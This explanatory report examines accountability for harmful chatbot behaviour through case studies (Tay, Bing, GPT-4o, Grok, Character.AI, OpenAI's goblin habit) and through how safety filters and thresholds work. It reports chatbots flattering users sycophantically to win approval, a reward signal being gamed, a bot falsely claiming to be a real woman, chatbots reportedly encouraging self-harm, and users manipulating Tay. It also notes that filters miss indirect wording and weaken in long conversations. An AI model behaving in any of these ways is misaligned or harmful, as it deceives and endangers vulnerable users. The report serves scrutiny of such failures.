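# Accountability for harmful behaviour by AI chatbots after public incidents

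## What accountability for a chatbot involves

Accountability for a chatbot means that someone outside the company responsible for it can demand an explanation of its behaviour, judge that explanation and impose consequences. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text. People use ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and similar products to look things up, write, and get advice on their health or personal problems. They use companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, for ongoing social or romantic relationships. Companies have had to answer publicly for what their chatbots write since at least 2016, when Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch over racist posts. Some of the cases from 2025 and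 2026 concern deaths, and bereaved families have taken several of these to court.

### How an answer comes about

The process starts with pre-training, long before a user types anything. The developer (the organisation that builds or trains the model) has the model predict the next word of a text, over and over. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early predictions are largely random. The training program repeatedly makes slight changes to the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, and after millions of sentences the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely continuations.

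A second stage, post-training, turns this model that continues text into one that behaves like an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then answers sample prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and the training program changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People at the company decide how much each signal counts.

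The next party is the deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users, which may also be the developer. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as tone or forbidden topics, which the model receives before the user's first message. The model then answers the user's messages one word or word fragment at a time, partly by chance, so the same question can yield different answers. Many products also run filters that block, replace or redirect messages. These filters are either rules or classifiers, which are models that score a message for a category such as self-harm.

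A harmful answer can originate in the training text, the reward signals, the system prompt, the conversation so far or a gap in the filter, and often in several of these together. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) stress that engineers cannot locate and patch such an error as they would an ordinary software bug. Companies also keep changing weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs a week later. An investigator therefore learns little by retyping the question, and needs the log of the original conversation together with the model version and the instructions in force at the time.

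### Two ways of learning from users

When people say that a chatbot learns from its users, they sometimes mean that users' messages change its behaviour while it is in use. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its exchanges on Twitter, and some users deliberately fed it offensive phrases. According to S&P Global (2026), most deployed systems do not update their weights while answering, and the apparent learning is mostly the model responding to the text in its prompt, including any documents the system has retrieved. The effect ends with the conversation unless the product has a memory feature that carries information about the user into later conversations.

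In the second process, the company collects conversations and ratings and trains a later version on them. OpenAI may do this with individual users' chats unless they opt out, and it excludes business customers' chats by default, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats from the pool.

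This second kind of learning went wrong in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout.

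The two processes differ in who makes the decisive choices. Users can spoil a chatbot like Tay within hours, though the company chose to expose it to them. With retraining, staff decide which data to include and how much a click should count, and the result reaches everyone who uses the new version. OpenAI accepted responsibility for this part of the April update, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The two processes may become harder to distinguish. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training models directly on real conversations and reports clear gains. Its experiments used a fixed set of data, but the paper's stated goal is a deployed model that updates continually.

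### Four kinds of harm

Tay's posts, which included Holocaust denial, belong to the first kind, abusive or hateful output.

Most of the lawsuits allege that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or violence. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, write that the chatbot reportedly told him he did not owe his parents survival, and that it did not suggest professional help. His parents have sued OpenAI, which responds that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he misused the product. The two accounts conflict on whether ChatGPT suggested help, which the conversation log could settle.

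A third kind consists of false statements that people rely on. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had episodes of confusion, set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. Falsehood is also the kind of harm that developers are least able to eliminate. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a model calibrated to its training data must produce hallucinations, or fluent but unsupported statements, at some minimum rate. That rate depends on the share of facts that occur only once in the data. If so, nobody can reasonably demand zero errors from a company, but one can still ask what it did to limit them and what it does once it knows of one.

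The fourth kind is sexual or privacy-violating content. Character.AI chatbots reportedly held sexually explicit conversations, and often started them, with a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Her case suggests that one user's conversations can fall into more than one category. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's answers sometimes contain personal information about people whose details appear repeatedly on the public internet.

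### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Much of the literature builds on a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose consequences, but Bovens holds that they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

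*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same sequence to AI and adds a last step, updating the system. This step suits chatbots because punishing a company for one conversation does little for the next user if the same model keeps answering the same way.

Much of what companies call accountability falls short of this definition. Publishing information is not enough for Bovens, because no particular forum has to examine it. A post-mortem, a company's published account of what caused an incident and what the company changed, supplies the explanation, but it amounts to accountability only if someone can question the company about what the post-mortem leaves out. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) separates this strict sense, accountability as a mechanism, from accountability as a virtue, in which "accountable" is a compliment meaning something like open and fair. The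 chapters that follow deal with mechanisms.

Accountability also differs from moral responsibility. According to Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accountability requires scrutiny from outside, while moral responsibility may rest on a person's own judgement of what they did. An organisation can be accountable without being morally at fault, for example under strict liability, where it must answer in law for an injury even if it took every care. An engineer may also feel responsible for a death that no forum examines.

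Legal liability is the duty, under the law of a particular place, to compensate someone or bear a penalty. It doesn't always bring an explanation, since a company can settle a claim on confidential terms. Officials can also ask for an explanation without a finding of legal fault. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to discuss why the company had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police.

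### Who has to answer

A chatbot cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense because, as *No One to Blame* (2026) explains, it lacks legal personhood, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. The study also warns that treating human-like software as an agent shifts accountability away from those who are actually responsible. An apology that a chatbot types after an incident is more predicted text and commits nobody to anything.

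Accountability falls on people and organisations. The developer controls the training data, the weights and the decision to release, and can produce test reports on the model. The deployer controls the system prompt, the filters and the rules of use, and holds the logs. For ChatGPT one company fills both roles, whereas a shop that puts a rented model on its website is only a deployer. Chaturvedi and colleagues place the user among those to whom the developer and deployer answer, rather than among those who are accountable. That is right for a child in distress, but less clearly so for the people who set out to corrupt Tay. Companies regularly cite misuse in their defence.

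Many people contribute to a chatbot, so an outsider can find it hard to establish who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. At worst, it leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody is held to account. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation accountable and let it deal with individuals internally. For chatbots there is often little alternative. Aaronson and Moreno searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none identified who on the company's staff, management or board was accountable for responsible AI.

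### Why a public incident often starts the process

An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, though legal definitions vary. Bovens observes that failures and disasters are what force officials in front of courts and parliamentary committees. The pattern carries over to chatbots because companies hold information that outsiders lack. Kun describes accountability as a way of managing this kind of inequality: the actor knows what happened, and the forum can often learn the details only with the actor's cooperation. Chatbot conversations are an extreme case, since usually only the user and the company have a record of them. Tay's posts on Twitter were public, and the reaction came within hours. But when a 29-year-old American woman died by suicide in February 2025, her parents took five months to discover that she had been discussing her mental health with ChatGPT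 at length.

Publicity breaks this monopoly on information. It also gives journalists and politicians a reason to ask questions, and bad press is itself a consequence in Bovens's sense. However, publicity gives a poor sample of the harms, because newspapers will report a death when there is a surviving chat log and a family willing to speak, but probably will not report a thousand people each following slightly wrong medical advice.

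### Five questions for every mechanism

Bovens's scheme, with detection added in front and repair behind, yields five questions to put to any proposed remedy:

1. Who detects the harm? Chaturvedi and colleagues note that an organisation cannot explain or correct an output that it has no means of identifying as wrong.
2. Whom must the company tell? Candidates include the user, the family, the police, a regulator and the public.
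3. Who must explain what happened, and can the recipient ask further questions?
4. Who pays for the injury? Without an answer, the cost stays with the person harmed.
5. Who can compel change, if the company would rather leave the chatbot as it is?

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how uneven accountability can be. OpenAI detected the problem itself over a weekend, from early usage and user feedback, and corrected it quickly. It then explained the failure in some detail on its website. Every step of the correction depended on the company's willingness to act. Its account mentions no outside body that it had to notify, no payment to anyone, and no authority that could have ordered it to withdraw the update.

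## Withdrawing, correcting and explaining a chatbot after an incident

A company that discovers a fault like the one in the April 2025 update can act within hours, because the chatbot runs on the company's servers and users do not have to install anything. The most drastic measure is to switch the chatbot off. This stops the harm, but users also lose everything useful the chatbot did, and the fault returns if the company switches it back on. A milder measure is to restrict the chatbot by disabling one feature, shortening conversations or excluding a group of users such as children, while everyone else keeps using the same model.

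Changing the system prompt is also quick, since adding or deleting one sentence can alter the model's answers without retraining. But the weights stay the same, so the repair lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction. A rollback replaces the faulty version, including its weights, with an earlier one, which helps only if the earlier one was sound. Retraining can remove the cause if the company has found it, but it usually takes weeks or months.

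Users can learn from a post-mortem what they were exposed to, and outsiders can check its claims, but it does not change the chatbot. Withdrawing, correcting or explaining a chatbot does not compensate anyone it has already harmed.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. The company had some reason to be confident about letting it learn from strangers, because Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. Microsoft had also foreseen some sensitive subjects. For example, Tay gave safe stock answers to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014.

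Many of Tay's worst tweets came from users writing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever followed. Outsiders still do not know whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay learned it. Tay produced other tweets without this command, such as when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered "It was made up".

Microsoft began by deleting individual tweets, but Tay posted more than 96,000, too many to handle one by one, and deleting them did not change whatever Tay had learned. Microsoft suspended the account 16 hours after launch. On 25 March, it apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. It admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and took full responsibility for the oversight. It did not say what the vulnerability was,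 so readers could not tell whether the fault lay in the repeat function, in the learning from users or in both, or judge a future repair.

Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, it accidentally put the account back online during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft then took it down permanently and released a successor, Zo, in December.

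### Bing's shorter conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, for a limited group of testers. In long conversations the chatbot produced threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft traced such behaviour to sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to adopt the tone of the user's messages. Both problems make sense for a language model, since a long, hostile exchange makes a hostile continuation more likely.

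Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft justified the limits by citing usage data in which the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In its announcement, Microsoft referred to long sessions that "confuse" the model but did not mention threats or declarations of love.

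The cap was a good quick fix because a deployer can impose it without changing the model's weights, and it prevents the long sessions in which the fault appears. But many users wanted longer chats, and in a follow-up post a few days later Microsoft acknowledged their requests and began to loosen the limits. The company also conceded that internal testing would not typically uncover such long and intricate sessions. It wrote that it was running a public preview precisely to find them, which meant that preview users were in effect doing part of the safety testing.

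By June 2023 the cap was 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Microsoft may have improved the model in the meantime or decided to accept the risk, but the brief announcement on Twitter gave no reason.

### The ChatGPT rollback

The fault in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI had trained the tendency into the model's weights, partly through a reward signal built from users' ratings, so a cap on conversation length would not have helped.

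In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI described several checks it had made before launching the update. Staff tested the model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It later said it had made "the wrong call" by launching the update on the basis of good test results and users' responses, despite the expert testers' concerns.

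The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to win.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise how it collected and used such feedback. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called this "relatively thin", but he compared OpenAI's second account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. There the company promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them well.

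OpenAI's second account also left things out. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the measures used in such tests but does not mention daily return, which had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees recalled that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements may be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests, but a reader of the post would not guess that it had taken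 place.

The more serious omission was that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so than the one it withdrew. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" responses. This was GG, released in late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They do not establish how many of these crises came after the rollback, or that ChatGPT caused them.

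A more thorough fix came only in August, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still unable to notice harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

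Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after a personality update. Correcting a chatbot can therefore distress users, and their reactions also put commercial pressure on the company. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

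### Grok's changing instructions

The problems with xAI's chatbot Grok came largely from its system prompt. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin attributed the instruction to a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin took the episode as proof that open prompts work.

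In the early hours of 14 May someone changed the prompt again. Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder reported that xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the previous prompt. The person responsible had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to make its review stricter, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, where developers share code. It did not disclose who had made the change.

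Outsiders could soon see the next change to Grok's prompt because xAI now published it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025). Fortune noted another line, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

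Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length the explanation that xAI gave at the end of that week. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff traced the problem to three lines by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time and compare the results. The first line described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to write engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI wrote that together these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. Microsoft had described a similar mirroring of tone in Bing, but as an unwanted habit of the model, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to do it. xAI removed the old instructions,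 restructured the system and published the new prompt.

That account is specific enough to test, and one part of it fails the test. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Either the published record was incomplete or the line had gone out of use before publication began, and in both cases outsiders could not have foreseen the incident. Willison recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, instead of manually.

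The New York Times used the published prompts to run 41 political questions through Grok under successive versions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok's business version, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the slant came from the prompt. The experiment measured political slant and did not reproduce the antisemitic posts, so it does not show how much the prompt's line about political incorrectness contributed to them. xAI withdrew that line after the scandal, but on 15 July it restored a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

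On the same day, xAI explained two further faults in its new model, Grok 4. The model sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own opinion, and when users asked for its surname, it could find "MechaHitler" on the web. Willison (2025) reproduces the fixes, which included an instruction not to trust outside sources on Grok's own identity. News of the first incident had contributed to the next one, a risk for any chatbot that searches the web.

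xAI was ahead of its larger rivals on this one measure of openness. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had disclosed its system prompts.

### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI lets users talk to characters that other users have created, and it had long removed individual characters after complaints. In October 2025, it took down several bots that journalists had reported. One character the journalists had found was modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter who claimed to be a child.

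On 29 October the company went much further, announcing that from 25 November users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) lists the pressures on the company: several lawsuits, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and critical press reports. SiliconANGLE (2025) put those affected at about 10% of the company's 20 million users. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from the promised date.

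In its statement, Character.AI cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a considerable concession, because better filters will not remove the risk if it lies partly in the relationship itself. The company did not apply the point to adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the features that foster emotional dependence remained in place for people over 18. She also asked what would happen to young users who suddenly lost a companion they depended on. She told Bloomberg Law, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, that the ban left the incentives behind the design unchanged.

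Ending open-ended chats for under-18s only works if Character.AI can tell who is under 18. The company planned to check ages with its own model and outside tools such as the identity verification service Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The campaign group ParentsTogether later complained that the company verified the ages of existing child accounts but not of new accounts registered as adult, which would let a child sign up again as an adult. The group also found disturbing scenarios in the interactive stories that Character.AI offers minors in place of chat.

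### The goblins of 2026

The most detailed of these post-mortems concerns a fault that hurt nobody. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. Some months later, staff noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Answers in that style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

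The investigators then compared pairs of answers to the same task, one with a creature and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answer with the creature higher. This did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, so they tracked the habit during training and found that it grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI explains this as a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creatures. OpenAI then reused model-written answers as training examples, and later models picked up the habit from them.

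OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which came out with the same habit, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. Reverting to the previous model would not have removed the habit, because that model had it too. If the loop had spread something dangerous, such as encouragement of delusions, the months between noticing the first signs and finding the cause would have mattered a great deal.

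### How the explanations compare

A useful post-mortem explains what caused the fault, identifies the decision that let it through, describes a fix and lets someone outside the company check it. The companies' statements vary widely in how well they meet these criteria.

| Statement | Cause given | Decision acknowledged | Fix | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | An attack on an unspecified vulnerability | Failure to foresee the attack | Withdrawal | Of the withdrawal only |
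| Microsoft on Bing, 2023 | Long sessions; mirroring of tone | None, though it admitted a gap in testing | Cap on turns | Of the cap, by any user |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, first post | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Only in general terms | Rollback | Of the answers, by any user |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, second post | Several changes combined, including user ratings | Launch despite testers' doubts | Rollback and new tests | Of the answers; not of the new tests |
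| xAI on Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | An unnamed employee's change | Old prompt restored, stricter review | Of later prompts, if xAI publishes them all |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Three old instructions | None | Instructions removed | Of the new prompt; not of the old lines |
| Character.AI, 2025 | None for any particular incident | None | Ban on open-ended chat for minors | Of the age check, by attempting to sign up |
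| OpenAI on goblins, 2026 | A reward signal and reused answers | A reward given "unknowingly" | Signal removed, data filtered | Of the frequency of the words |

Companies are much more willing to describe the mechanism behind a failure than the decisions that led to it. The exception is OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o, in which the company describes choosing between two courses of action and admits that it chose the wrong one. In its July statement, xAI quotes the faulty lines word for word but does not say who wrote them, why they were still in the system or who approved the update that revived them. By its own account, xAI had promised two months earlier that no employee would be able to alter the prompt without review, but it does not say in the quoted statement whether this update went through that review.

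Character.AI's ban is the most far-reaching restriction among these cases. It came nearly two years after the death of the 13-year-old in Colorado, and the announcement did not explain what had gone wrong in her conversations or anyone else's. The company may have said so little partly because lawsuits were pending and an admission could be used as evidence against it. The goblin investigation may include so many figures because publishing them carried less legal risk.

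### Speed and knowledge against selective disclosure

One argument for leaving explanations to the companies is speed. OpenAI published its second account a week after completing the rollout, and xAI identified three lines of text within days. A court or regulator would have taken months to get that far, and the public would have had only rumours in the meantime. Companies also have inside knowledge. Any user could have counted mentions of goblins, but only OpenAI's staff could compare reward scores across its training data. A detailed voluntary account can also teach other developers what to test for, and OpenAI published the weaknesses of its own launch process without a subpoena.

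However, companies choose what they disclose, and the gaps in these accounts do not look random. OpenAI explained the reward signal but left out the daily return rate and the sycophancy of the version it restored. The public learned those facts because employees talked to reporters, some anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. xAI blamed old code for an incident that came within days of a deliberate, public change in the same direction. These accounts could all be truthful and still leave readers with too favourable a picture.

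The objection is strongest when a company's statement concerns motives, commercial trade-offs or the quality of the remedy, and weaker when outsiders can test the statement. This is a reason to value standing disclosures, such as a complete public history of system prompts, above explanations written after a scandal, because the company has to make standing disclosures before it knows which parts will embarrass it. Such disclosures would not reveal faults in the model's weights. To investigate those, an outside body would need access to the replaced versions of the model and to the test results the company relied on when it decided to launch.

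Promises about future conduct are the hardest part to verify. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when other results looked good. In September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). This decision was consistent with the promise, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

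## Filtering what a chatbot says

Unlike withdrawals, rollbacks and post-mortems, which come after a chatbot has failed, filtering takes place before the user reads the answer. It covers every message, including those that journalists will never hear about.

### The path of one message

An input classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 in every category it covers. The message "I don't see the point of going on" might score 0.78 for self-harm and 0.02 for violence. The company decides in advance how the system responds to each score. A message with low scores passes through unchanged, while a high score may immediately bring up a crisis-line message or send the conversation to a more careful model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in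 steps before answering.

The message then reaches a model with its own safety training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond supportively. It also trains them to refer people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI describes this logic as "built into model behavior", so the referral comes from the model's training rather than a fixed rule. The same message may therefore produce a helpline number in one conversation and none in another. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer, rather than always refuse outright, where the details could be dangerous.

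An output classifier then scores the drafted answer, so the system can still block a harmful one when the model's training fails. If the model wrongly complied with 5 of every 100 dangerous requests and the classifier missed a fifth of those answers, one in 100 would reach the user. In practice, both are likely to fail on the same indirect wording, so the rate would be higher. OpenAI automatically blocks answers that its classifiers identify as violating the model's safety training, and it applies stronger protections to minors and to people who are not logged in.

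If the draft fails the check, the system can block it, replace it with a safer answer or show a crisis-line message. Blocking keeps dangerous information from the user, but a person in distress then gets no reply. A safer answer keeps the conversation going but depends on the model writing it well. The crisis-line message is the easiest to get right because it can be fixed text, and it can accompany an ordinary answer.

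### Where to set the threshold

The company chooses the threshold a score must pass to trigger action. A high threshold makes the classifier miss more dangerous messages (false negatives), while a low one makes it flag more harmless ones (false positives).

The table shows the trade-off for a million messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. The classifier's performance is invented for the example.

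| Threshold | At-risk messages caught | At-risk messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 475 | 25 | 20,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 18 false alarms for each additional message caught. Lowering it further, to 0.2, adds 240 for each. A better classifier would improve every row, but false alarms accumulate whenever the thing sought is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

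Whether 20,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the company does in response to them. Adding a helpline number to 20,000 harmless conversations is a nuisance, blocking them would make the product worse for many people, and calling the police over them would be indefensible. A company can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for showing the helpline number and a much higher one for drastic steps. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier rated its severity too low. It said it was adjusting its thresholds but published neither the old settings nor the new ones.

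### Words and context

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It would flag harmless messages such as "this homework is killing me" or a student's question about *Romeo and Juliet*, but miss "I don't see the point of going on", which contains no alarming word. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations about mental health, points out that people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or trauma without asking for crisis support, so testing whether a chatbot recognises one explicit cry for help is not enough to show that it is safe.

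Classifiers learn from examples and handle unfamiliar wording better, but they can also rely too heavily on obvious phrases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026, found in tests that ChatGPT avoided a romantic reply when a teenage account wrote "I want to kiss you", but answered as a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?"

Some messages are alarming only in light of earlier ones, such as a request for help with a letter to one's family after a week of talk about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company tries to catch such cases. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety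 concern.

In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others. Within single long conversations, the increases were 50% and 16%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

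Even a filter that scored every individual message perfectly would miss some harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. In one, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI persona. They conclude that such a case can end in harm even if no single exchange crosses a safety threshold, and they recommend evaluating entire sessions.

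### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its training.

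OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, but the model may continue in the tone of a long, dark conversation, as Bing's chatbot did when it gave hostile replies in 2023. A classifier that scores each message separately does not have this weakness, but it also cannot take context into account. Using both kinds of safeguard makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In late 2026, models still scored lower in longer conversations. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models from several developers, which scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on those with a single turn. Some of that gap may reflect harder material in the longer conversations.

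### Estimating age

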